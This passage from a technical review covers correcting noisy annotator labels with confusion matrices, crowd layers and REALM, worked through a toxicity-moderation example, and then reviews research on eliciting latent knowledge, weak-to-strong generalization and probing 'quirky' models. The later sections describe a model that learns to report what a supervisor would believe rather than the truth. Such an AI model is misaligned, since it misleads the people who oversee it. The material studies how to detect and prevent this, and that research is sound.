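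Patrini and colleagues prove that, with the right matrix and unlimited data, minimising the corrected loss on the source's labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on true labels. As in the tensor methods, the matrix must be non-singular.

### Backward correction

Backward correction leaves the model's predictions alone and changes the loss, multiplying the vector of losses for each possible label by the inverse of the confusion matrix. For the source above, the corrected losses are

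- after a "toxic" label: 3 × (loss if toxic) − 2 × (loss if harmless)
- after a "not toxic" label: −⅓ × (loss if toxic) + 1⅓ × (loss if harmless).

On a toxic comment, the source gives these labels 40% and 60% of the time, and the average equals the loss for "toxic". The same holds for harmless comments. For any model, the average loss therefore equals the loss on true labels, which is a stronger guarantee than forward correction offers.

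But backward correction is unstable. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.8, the corrected loss after a "toxic" label is 3 × 0.22 − 2 × 1.61 = −2.55, and it falls without limit as the model becomes more certain. A flexible network can lower its loss by becoming more certain about individual comments instead of learning anything general. Forward correction did better in experiments by Patrini and colleagues, and it is now more common.

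### When the matrix is uninformative or wrong

Suppose a source marks 40% of toxic comments and 40% of non-toxic comments as toxic. Its labels contain no information about which comments are toxic, so no correction can recover it. The expected share of "toxic" labels is 0.4 for every value of p, so the forward loss is the same whatever the model predicts, and the model learns nothing from this source. Backward correction cannot be used because the matrix has no inverse.

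A nearly uninformative source is more dangerous, because an error in its matrix can look like a signal. Recovering p requires dividing by the difference between the source's two rates of marking comments as toxic. For the 40%/10% source, this difference is 0.3, so a one-point error in the observed share moves the estimate by 3.3 points. For the careful moderator, whose rates are 95% and 5%, the same error moves the estimate by only 1.1 points.

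The table shows what happens to a comment with a true probability of 0.8 if the platform has the wrong matrix for the 40%/10% source.

| Assumed share of toxic comments marked toxic | Assumed share of harmless comments marked toxic | Estimated probability of toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | 10% (correct) | 0.80 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 35% | 10% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.20 |

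The last row is the mirror solution.

Patrini and colleagues identified estimating the matrix as the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness. For backward correction, they suggest mixing the matrix with a perfect source's matrix before inverting it, which corrects less but more safely. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026) estimate the matrix from how often annotators agree, then use either correction. Their bound on the error in the inverse matrix grows with 1/λ², where λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, approaches zero as the labels become uninformative. They assume that annotators err independently and give the right label more than half the time in every class, so their guarantees cover neither a shared slur rule nor the 40%/10% source.

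### What one matrix does to the slur rule

The slur-marking moderator's confusion matrix is informative, but it gives a single error rate for all harmless comments. The moderator labels 24% of them "toxic" overall, including every one that quotes a slur and 5% of the rest. A model that assumes a 24% rate throughout will treat a "toxic" label on a comment quoting a slur as fairly good evidence that the comment is toxic.

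The next table gives the probability a model would learn to assign to the label "toxic" for harmless comments that quote a slur. It assumes plenty of data, exact matrices, and a model that can tell quotations from attacks.

| Treatment of the moderators' labels | Three in ten follow the slur rule | Six in ten follow the slur rule |
|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | 34% | 62% |
| Log-odds weights based on accuracy | 26% | 52% |
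| Forward correction, one matrix per moderator | 17% | 54% |
| Slur-marking moderators discarded | 5% | 5% |
| Forward correction, separate matrices for comments with and without slurs | 0% | 0% |

The single matrix halves the damage when three in ten moderators are slur-marking, but leaves the model on the wrong side of 50% when six in ten are. Splitting the matrix solves the problem because both rates become 100% for comments with a slur. The corrected loss then ignores the moderator's labels on those comments and still uses the rest.

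The split is easy here only because somebody has already identified slurs as the cause. A network could in principle learn a different matrix for every comment, but that takes a lot of data. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) compared such a method with one that uses a fixed matrix per annotator, in tasks with few labels, and the fixed matrices performed much better. It is more realistic to learn two matrices per moderator, split by a feature that the audit has shown to matter, than one for every comment.

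### A perfect matrix is not enough

Forward correction can fail in practice even with the exact matrix. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers this way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Accuracy rose at first, then fell until the corrected model was no better than one trained without correction.

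Forward correction can fail because a large network can memorise individual labels. The method's guarantee holds for the average over many labels for each kind of item, but most training sets have only one label per item. For a single "toxic" label from the 40%/10% source, the corrected loss is −log(0.1 + 0.3p), where p is the network's predicted probability that the comment is toxic. This loss is lowest at p = 1. For a "not toxic" label, the loss is −log(0.9 − 0.3p), which is lowest at p = 0. A network that fits every comment perfectly therefore copies the source's labels, including "not toxic" for the 60% of toxic comments that the source missed.

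In Feng and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, forward correction scored within half a point of ordinary training at every rate of random error. When the errors depended on the class, it scored 87.2%, compared with 85.0% for ordinary training. Another method made memorisation harder by training only a simple classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network and using Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples. The method raised accuracy from 42.9% to 82.5% with 90% random errors, but scored only 80.2% with class-dependent errors, worse than ordinary training.

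Collecting more labels per item also helped steadily, up to the ten that Feng and colleagues tried, so the platform has a reason to have several moderators label the same comment even when it knows all their matrices. If it cannot afford the extra labels, it should at least stop training when accuracy on some reference labels begins to fall. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) treats this late decline as an unsolved problem in a method that is still widely used.

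### The crowd layer

Forward correction needs the matrices in advance, but the network in *Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) learns them during training. A crowd layer on top of the ordinary output contains a matrix for each annotator, which turns the network's shared prediction into a prediction of that annotator's label. Training compares this prediction with the label the annotator gave, and adjusts the matrix and the rest of the network together. After training, the researchers remove the crowd layer and use the shared output.

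The mirror solution, in which the shared output swaps the classes and every annotator's matrix swaps them back, fits the labels equally well here too. Rodrigues and Pereira therefore start each matrix at the identity, which amounts to assuming that every annotator is right until the data show otherwise. They found that giving each annotator more parameters than a matrix caused problems of this kind. They also assume that random and adversarial annotators are not a large majority.

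They tested the layer on photographs of dogs and cats with five simulated annotators. One guessed, and another labelled most cats as dogs. They also used LabelMe, a set of outdoor scenes in eight classes that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had labelled with 69% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Training method | Dogs and cats (%) | LabelMe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then training | 71.4 | 76.7 |
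| Dawid-Skene, then training | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Predict each annotator, then combine with learned weights | 76.8 | 82.4 |
| EM with a network as the classifier | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Crowd layer | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| True labels | 84.9 | 90.0 |

The method with learned weights can reduce an annotator's influence but cannot map their labels to different ones, and it performed worse than the crowd layer on both tasks. The results for the crowd layer and EM (the method of Raykar and colleagues with a deeper network) were too close to show which was better. The crowd layer has the advantage of training in a single pass of ordinary optimisation. It remains a standard baseline, for instance in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026). That paper also uses CoNAL as a baseline. CoNAL adds a component for errors common to all annotators and uses a second network to determine whether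 each label reflects the common component or the individual one.

A platform should be wary of treating a learned matrix as a measure of how often a moderator errs. In *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis*, Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues trained a similar layer on hotel reviews, with one matrix for male reviewers and one for female reviewers, after replacing 80% of the men's ratings with random ones. The women's ratings matched the model's own predictions on about 90% of reviews, but the matrix learned with standard cross-entropy gave a figure of 77%. For the men, the figures were about 60% and 55%. Removing the logarithm from the loss brought the learned matrices close to the measured ones. Because a matrix can improve the classifier and still misstate how often someone errs, decisions about people should rest on an audit.

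### Sharing information across a group

A matrix for each moderator takes many labels to estimate, and a new moderator has none. GroupAnno, which Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, proposed, builds each annotator's rates from parts:

annotator's rate = overall average + effect of each group the annotator belongs to + individual effect.

One such equation models the share of toxic comments that the annotator marks toxic, and another models the share of harmless comments that the annotator marks harmless. An EM algorithm estimates all the effects along with the classifier. If moderators correctly mark 90% of harmless comments on average, and those from one training course mark 14 points fewer, the platform can initially estimate 76% for a newcomer from that course and adjust the estimate as labels arrive.

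The study grouped annotators by demographics. On Wikipedia comments that both groups had labelled, native speakers of English marked 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers marked 11.8%. GroupAnno assumes one true label per comment and treats such a gap as bias, whereas NUTMEG gives each group its own true answer. Whether it is fair to treat the gap as bias depends on why the groups disagree, which GroupAnno does not take into account.

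The gains were small. On the toxicity data, a classifier trained with GroupAnno had an F1 score of 0.962, compared with 0.957 for the method of Raykar and colleagues and 0.951 for majority voting. The confidence intervals for GroupAnno and the Raykar method overlap. The test used only comments on which more than 80% of annotators agreed, which left out those where group differences matter most. It also treated the majority label as the truth, so a bias that most annotators shared would have counted as correct.

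### REALM

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe a simpler method for fine-tuning language models. REALM learns one number for each annotator, the expertise β, which lies between 0 and 1. For a task with K possible labels, it assumes that annotator i gives label y to item x with probability

βᵢ p(y|x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

In REALM, as in MACE, the annotator either knows the answer, with probability β, or guesses, but REALM assumes the guesses are spread evenly among the labels. This is forward correction with a very restricted confusion matrix, which has one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else, both set by β. REALM fits β and the model's weights together by minimising the negative log-probability of the observed labels. At β = 1 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

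Differentiating the loss shows how β scales a label's influence. Each label pushes the model in the same direction as under cross-entropy, but with its strength multiplied by

βp / (βp + (1 − β)/K),

which is the probability that the annotator was not guessing. On a two-class task, a label from an annotator with β = 0.9 keeps 94% of its normal influence if the model already gives that label a probability of 0.8, and 64% if the model gives it 0.1. With β = 0.1, the figures are 15% and 2%.

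REALM therefore gives less weight to labels that the model gives a low probability, as well as to labels from weak annotators. Its estimate of an annotator's β rises when the model gives that annotator's label a probability above 1/K, and falls when the probability is lower. As in the method of Raykar and colleagues, an annotator who keeps disagreeing with the model loses influence, even if the model is wrong.

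### REALM on labels from real annotators

Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a family of fairly small language models, on four datasets labeled by real annotators. The annotator pools combined those who agreed most with the reference and those who agreed least. Each item had a single label in one setting, so there was nothing to aggregate, while in the other the model or the aggregation method received every label. The table shows test accuracy for the 250-million-parameter model.

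| Dataset (number of classes) | One label: equal weight | One label: REALM | All labels: equal weight | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (2) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| WikiToxicity (3) | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| SentPolarity (2) | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
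| GoEmotions (7) | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

On WikiAttack, whose annotators judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, REALM with one label per item closed two thirds of the gap between weighting all labels equally and training on reference labels. With the 780-million-parameter model, its lead over equal weighting on WikiAttack was smaller, at 89.2% against 85.7%. The GoEmotions raters were trained and about equally good, so REALM had no advantage over equal weighting there.

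REALM's lead over Dawid-Skene was smaller, at 0.7 to 3.2 points on the first three datasets. Dawid-Skene fixed one label per item before training, while REALM could update its estimates of the annotators as the model improved. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not compare REALM with the crowd layer or any other method that learns a full matrix during training. Their results show that tracking who gave each label helps, but not that one number per annotator is the best way to do it.

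### REALM on planted errors

Ghiasvand and colleagues also planted errors in five sets of multiple-choice questions, using three artificial annotators who each labelled a separate part of the data. In the hardest condition, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Uniform errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, asymmetric errors fell mostly on the next option in the list, and systematic errors shifted the answer by a fixed number of places that depended on the annotator.

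The table gives accuracy for the 780-million-parameter model in that condition, with REALM first in each pair and equal weighting second.

| Dataset (number of options) | Uniform | Asymmetric | Systematic | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (4) | 57.6 / 53.7 | 57.7 / 53.0 | 57.5 / 55.0 | 64.8 |
| OpenBookQA (4) | 69.7 / 61.4 | 69.0 / 57.8 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 71.6 |
| RiddleSense (5) | 60.4 / 50.4 | 59.7 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 50.1 | 67.8 |
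| PubMedQA (3) | 57.7 / 43.9 | 58.9 / 36.0 | 62.1 / 61.1 | 71.3 |
| PIQA (2) | 76.5 / 26.3 | 77.1 / 27.6 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 77.8 |

Equal weighting scored 75.6% on PIQA with systematic errors and 26.3% with uniform ones, although the annotators were supposed to be equally accurate in both cases. The rule for planting systematic errors, given in the appendix to *REALM*, explains the gap. When annotator i errs on a question whose correct option is t, the planted label is option (t + i + 1) mod K, where K is the number of options and "mod K" means that the count returns to the start after the last option. If the annotators are numbered from 0, the second annotator's label moves two places from the correct option. PIQA has only two options, so this leads back to the correct one, and all of the second annotator's "errors" are correct answers.

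The results confirm this reading. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested the second annotator at 50% and 90% accuracy instead of 10%, keeping the other two annotators the same. On PIQA with systematic errors, equal weighting scored exactly the same in all three conditions at each model size, as it would if the second annotator were always right.

With three options, the third annotator's answer moves three places, so it also returns to the correct option. As a result, 67% of the labels on PIQA and PubMedQA were correct under systematic errors in the hardest condition, instead of the intended 37%. REALM scored below equal weighting in only ten of 162 comparisons, and seven of those were on PubMedQA with systematic errors. The accidentally correct labels are a more likely cause of the PubMedQA losses, since they left few bad labels for REALM to discount. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute these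 losses to PubMedQA's small training set, but REALM never lost on PubMedQA with uniform or asymmetric errors.

Only the datasets with four or five options test systematic errors as intended. On those datasets, REALM's average lead with the largest model was 6.9 points under systematic errors, close to its 7.4 points under uniform errors. The paper's average lead over all five datasets falls from 17.3 points under uniform errors to 4.8 under systematic errors, which makes systematic errors look much harder for REALM than they were.

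Even these three datasets do not test what happens when annotators make the same mistake. Each annotator's wrong answers were shifted by a different number of places, so the errors were spread across different wrong options. On a four-option question, the correct option still received 37% of the labels, and no wrong option received more than 30%. If the two bad annotators had followed the same false rule, one wrong option would have received 60%.

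### Sources worse than chance

Ghiasvand and colleagues call the annotators with 10% accuracy "near-random", but random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four. On PIQA, which has two options, these annotators are inverted sources when errors are uniform. Most of the labels were wrong, so under equal weighting the model learned to give the wrong answer and scored 26.3%. Reversing its answers would have scored 73.7%.

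Like MACE, REALM cannot represent such a source. On a two-class task, it expects a "toxic" label with probability

βp + (1 − β)/2,

which rises with p for any positive β and stays at one half when β is zero. An annotator who is right 10% of the time gives a "toxic" label with probability 0.9 − 0.8p, which falls as p rises. The closest REALM can come is β = 0, and the learned values for the two 10% annotators on PIQA were indeed 0.00. The method discards them, because no non-negative weight can turn a label into evidence against itself.

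Training can use a confusion matrix to correct for a source's pattern of errors. Suppose the model gives a comment a 0.8 probability of being toxic, and an annotator who is right 10% of the time marks it toxic. Forward correction calculates the probability of that label as 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and training on the label moves the model's estimate down towards 0.08/0.26 = 0.31. A "not toxic" label would move it up towards 0.97.

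The loss from discarding labels is just as large for the systematic errors on four-option questions. Consider an annotator who gives the right option 10% of the time and the option two places along 90% of the time. If the four options are equally likely to be correct, each label supplies 1.53 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right one. An annotator with the two percentages reversed supplies exactly as much. REALM drops the mostly wrong annotators, which discards about two thirds of the usable information. On ARC and RiddleSense it finished about seven points below a model trained on reference labels, so the discarded labels might have helped.

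However, a matrix learned from the labels alone would be risky here because two of the three annotators are bad. When all three labelled every question and their errors were uniform, the 250-million-parameter model trained on Dawid-Skene's labels scored 35.1% on PIQA and 19.4% on OpenBookQA, well below its scores with equal weighting. A crowd layer that starts from the identity matrix relies on a similar assumption that the majority is reliable.

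The problem also affected REALM. On PIQA, a model that gives reversed answers and trusts the two inverted annotators fits the labels better than a correct model that trusts only the good one. REALM found the correct solution only when β could change quickly. With the 250-million-parameter model, it scored 66% at the two highest learning rates for β and 39–42% at the three lowest. Presumably Flan-T5 started with enough correct answers for REALM to identify the good annotator, as long as β adjusted before the bad labels changed those answers. A team without reference labels could not have told which learning rate had worked.

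A few reference labels remove most of this risk. A source that is right 10% of the time matches five or more of ten reference labels only about once in 600 times, so ten checks per annotator are enough to tell an inverted source from one that is right 90% of the time. The platform can then start each matrix from the correct side. For the slur-marking moderators, it should draw the checks from comments that contain slurs.

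## Can a language model come to know better than the sources it learned from?

The corrections in the previous section draw on what a platform knows about its moderators. A pretrained language model can also draw on what it learned before it saw any of their labels. It has trained on a lot of text in which people quote slurs, object to them and argue about them, so it may be able to tell a quotation from an attack even if the moderators treat the two alike. Researchers can test this on items that the moderators get wrong, by checking whether the correct answer appears in the model's output or can be read from its internal activity.

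### Reporting the truth or predicting the supervisor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary vault where an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief fakes the camera's picture, an accurate prediction has to take the fake into account, so the information that the diamond is gone must be somewhere inside the AI. The owners train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using people's answers as labels.

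Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the prediction model has inferred into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers wherever people understand what happened, but only the translator is right when the picture is fake.

If all the labels are correct, both reporters fit them equally well, and the outcome depends on which kind of solution training favours. Patterned errors favour the simulator because it can predict them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way. A translator that gives the true answer, and allows for a 1% chance that any label is wrong, has a cross-entropy of 0.081 bits per label, or about 808 bits in total. A perfect simulator has a loss of zero. Training will tend to produce the simulator unless something else favours the translator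 by more than 808 bits. If the errors are random, the simulator cannot predict them either and loses its advantage.

Christiano and colleagues consider data errors easier to deal with than the tie that remains when the data are perfect. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, training a second model to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most influence disputed cases. These measures suit slips and oversights better than belief conflicts. A moderator who believes in the slur rule is confident about it, and if six moderators in ten share the belief, their labels will not stand out.

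### Strong students with weak supervisors

Whether real models behave like translators or simulators is an empirical matter. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it by training a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

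(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were answering 22 sets of two-choice language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of several chatbot responses people prefer.

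| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most effective change to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Chatbot preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the responses without the preference labels |

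Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task. The largest improvement on language questions came from the confidence method, which adds a loss term that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse.

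The method relies on the student's initial predictions being better than the supervisor's labels. Chance and Chang's results make that doubtful for slurs, so the method might only make the student more confident in the platform's mistake.

### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. With ordinary training, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%. Then they must agree on at least 10% of items where the supervisor is wrong, so the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

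Larger student models copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do not easily reproduce the mistakes of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

The copying also increased during training. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language questions and 5 more on chatbot preferences. Burns and colleagues do not count this as a valid method because finding the best moment requires correct labels.

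### Errors that are easy to copy

A small model's mistakes are irregular and may be hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues therefore built supervisors whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly. They used one language model to turn each science question into a list of numbers, called features. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them.

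The student barely improved on these supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, the student reached roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the errors were added. It removed the random errors but kept the patterned ones. This fits Li and Cai's analysis, in which a student reproduces the part of the error that it can represent.

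Another experiment made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to each question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence method. Results with the confidence method varied widely between tasks, and it still helped on a few of them.

A mistake triggered by a single word is also easy to copy. When Burns and colleagues planted errors in the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. The headline figures for weak-to-strong training are therefore probably too optimistic for the slur rule. They may also be too optimistic for future models supervised by people, because training on human writing involves predicting human mistakes far more often than a smaller model's mistakes.

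### Where the extra knowledge comes from

A student that beats its supervisor has usually learned from other sources. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text probably contained many of the questions in some form, along with good answers. If so, the weak labels only have to show the student which task to perform. Krestnikov's models learned from scratch, with no other source to draw on, and mostly showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule.

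An experiment with images reduces this concern. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on the task. The students used features from DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. They recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet and their ceilings without training on any ground-truth labels. Pictures of the same kind of object tend to have similar features, and this structure was enough to correct some of AlexNet's mistakes. It is less clear that unlabelled comments have a similar structure that separates harmless quotations from attacks the way a platform's policy does.

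### Theoretical limits

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives bounds on a student's error in classification. The main limits are the weak model's accuracy and calibration, and a training objective that rewards fitting the weak labels. This suggests starting with a good supervisor and not training for too long. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting numbers or probabilities can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its source and be worse, as Li and Cai's example of two worlds with the same labels shows.

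Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They consider a model that has learned several hidden concepts, which for moderation might include "judge a comment by its meaning" and "judge a comment by its words". In their framework, the target task changes only how often each concept applies, while the weak labels contain a bias that the strong model doesn't know about. Training on those labels then leaves an error that no amount of weak data removes.

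An alternative is label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes new labels itself. The model has to infer the intended concept from the examples, and it sometimes infers the wrong one. Somerstep and colleagues show that the refined labels come from a mixture of concepts:

share of concept k = Σ (intended share of concept k′) × (probability of inferring k when k′ is intended).

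The last term is a confusion matrix for concepts instead of labels. If the platform wants comments judged by their meaning but the model infers "by their words" 20% of the time, it will relabel about 20% of harmless comments that quote a slur as "toxic", however many comments it relabels. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that would avoid this error, but consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their theorems concern whether a student can match perfect training, so they don't rule out students that beat their supervisors by a wide margin.

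### Choosing which weak labels to trust

A student has fewer errors to copy if someone removes them before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) looked for signs of error in the weak teacher's internal activity, which may separate right answers from wrong ones better than the teacher's stated confidence does. Using questions with reference answers, they trained a small network to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from the teacher's last layer at the final word or word fragment. For most tasks, they then applied the network to a different dataset of the same type, and trained the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

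The table shows accuracy for some of the larger students. The last three columns use the same number of training examples.

| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher (%) | Student before training (%) | Unfiltered weak labels (%) | Filtered weak labels (%) | Reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
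| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtered labels beat unfiltered ones in every row and came close to reference labels in the first three. But the students trained on filtered labels had few errors to overcome. On general knowledge, 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct, so the result mainly shows that a weak teacher's activations can reveal which of its answers are right.

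Before any training, the largest Qwen3 student had already closed 78% of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling on general knowledge, by the measure that Burns and colleagues use. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student, so the two groups' recovery figures are not comparable. In the last row, Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that filtering recovers 76%, but Burns and colleagues' measure gives 50%, up from 38% without filtering.

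The chess result in the fourth row, where weak labels beat reference labels, comes mostly from choosing good puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the reference moves, which changed about 5% of the labels, the student scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% using the teacher's moves. A chess engine rated many of the teacher's supposed errors as stronger than the reference move, so some of the remaining difference may come from mistakes in the reference.

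Agreement between two weak teachers was a less dependable filter. The three largest Qwen3 students scored about one point lower when trained on general-knowledge answers that two teachers shared than when trained on unfiltered labels. The same filter helped the larger OLMo2 students. Filtering by agreement can select questions that are easy for both teachers, and it can also keep errors that they share.

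A team can also use reference labels to decide how strict the filter should be. If n of the retained labels have reference answers and a share r of them are wrong, then for a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is below

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 6 errors in 300 checks and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2% + 7.1% = 9.1%. But this covers only the average. All six errors could be harmless comments that quote a slur, and the student would learn them as a rule.

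More basically, the moderation platform cannot apply the method to its human moderators, because it cannot read their internal activity. It could use trust scores if a small language model supplied the labels and the reference examples included quoted slurs. The filter might then discard most of the model's labels on comments that quote slurs, leaving the student to rely on its pretraining for those comments. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the scores became less reliable when they moved the filter to a different task format, and they leave noisy human labels to future work.

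### Cues to a source's reliability

A model could also learn from its training text which sources to trust. The formality experiments of Li, Cao and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that writing style can act as a cue to reliability, but pretrained models already associate formal writing with accuracy. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used cues that meant nothing before the experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

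They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, or aliases. The training text included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for the source. It also included questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living, with answers. The experiment had two stages:

1. In the first, the model trained on definitions and questions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer was "queen". Definitions with another tag never did.
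2. In the second, the same model trained on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions. Nothing in this text showed whether a definition was right.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, counting an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. The model did better on aliases defined with the reliable tag. It had learned about the source in the first stage and relied more on that source's new statements, although this did not lower its loss in the second stage.

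Several controls support this reading. The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases and a new division of the people into groups, so the difference can't be explained by particular tags or aliases, or by which people were in each group. The model fitted both kinds of definition equally well, so it had not simply failed to memorise the unreliable source's statements. Questions about aliases it had never seen gave a baseline for guessing, which was above zero because some questions, such as those about gender, have few possible answers.

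Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". The differences were larger when they asked for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image classifier. In T5, a model with a different design, the effect was unclear or absent.

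One control complicates the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable source. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. On that test, it had learned to discount the unreliable source but not to favor the reliable source over an unknown one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

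### Judging a statement by its source

In another version, each tag was only partly reliable. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on definitions that agreed with the answers about the same alias. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true ones with the bad tag.

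This habit makes sense when sources make random mistakes, but it would work badly for the slur-marking moderator, whose overall record is good despite the errors on quoted slurs. The model would have to learn that the moderator is unreliable on comments with slurs, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test combinations of source and topic.

Their experiment also defined reliability as agreement with the answers in the training data, which served as reference labels. If most moderators follow the slur rule, a model might therefore learn to discount the careful ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a similar danger with conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can seem reliable because so much other text agrees with them.

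Researchers only partly understand how the cue takes effect. After the first stage, a training step on a definition moved the model's parameters closer to the direction that would improve its answers about that alias when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. The first stage may therefore have changed how much the model learned from each source, without the model needing to recall the source when answering. Consistent with this, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried when the model was answering a question about that alias.

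### Knowledge behind a wrong answer

A model that has learned to repeat a source's mistakes may still represent the correct answer internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a false rule when it contained "Bob".

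Bob's errors all followed patterns. On addition problems, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he based his answer on whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "not" or "never". This closely resembles the slur rule, since one word decides the label regardless of what the sentence means.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict Alice's correct labels, using only prompts with her name. They applied the probes unchanged to prompts with Bob's name, where the model itself gave Bob's wrong answers.

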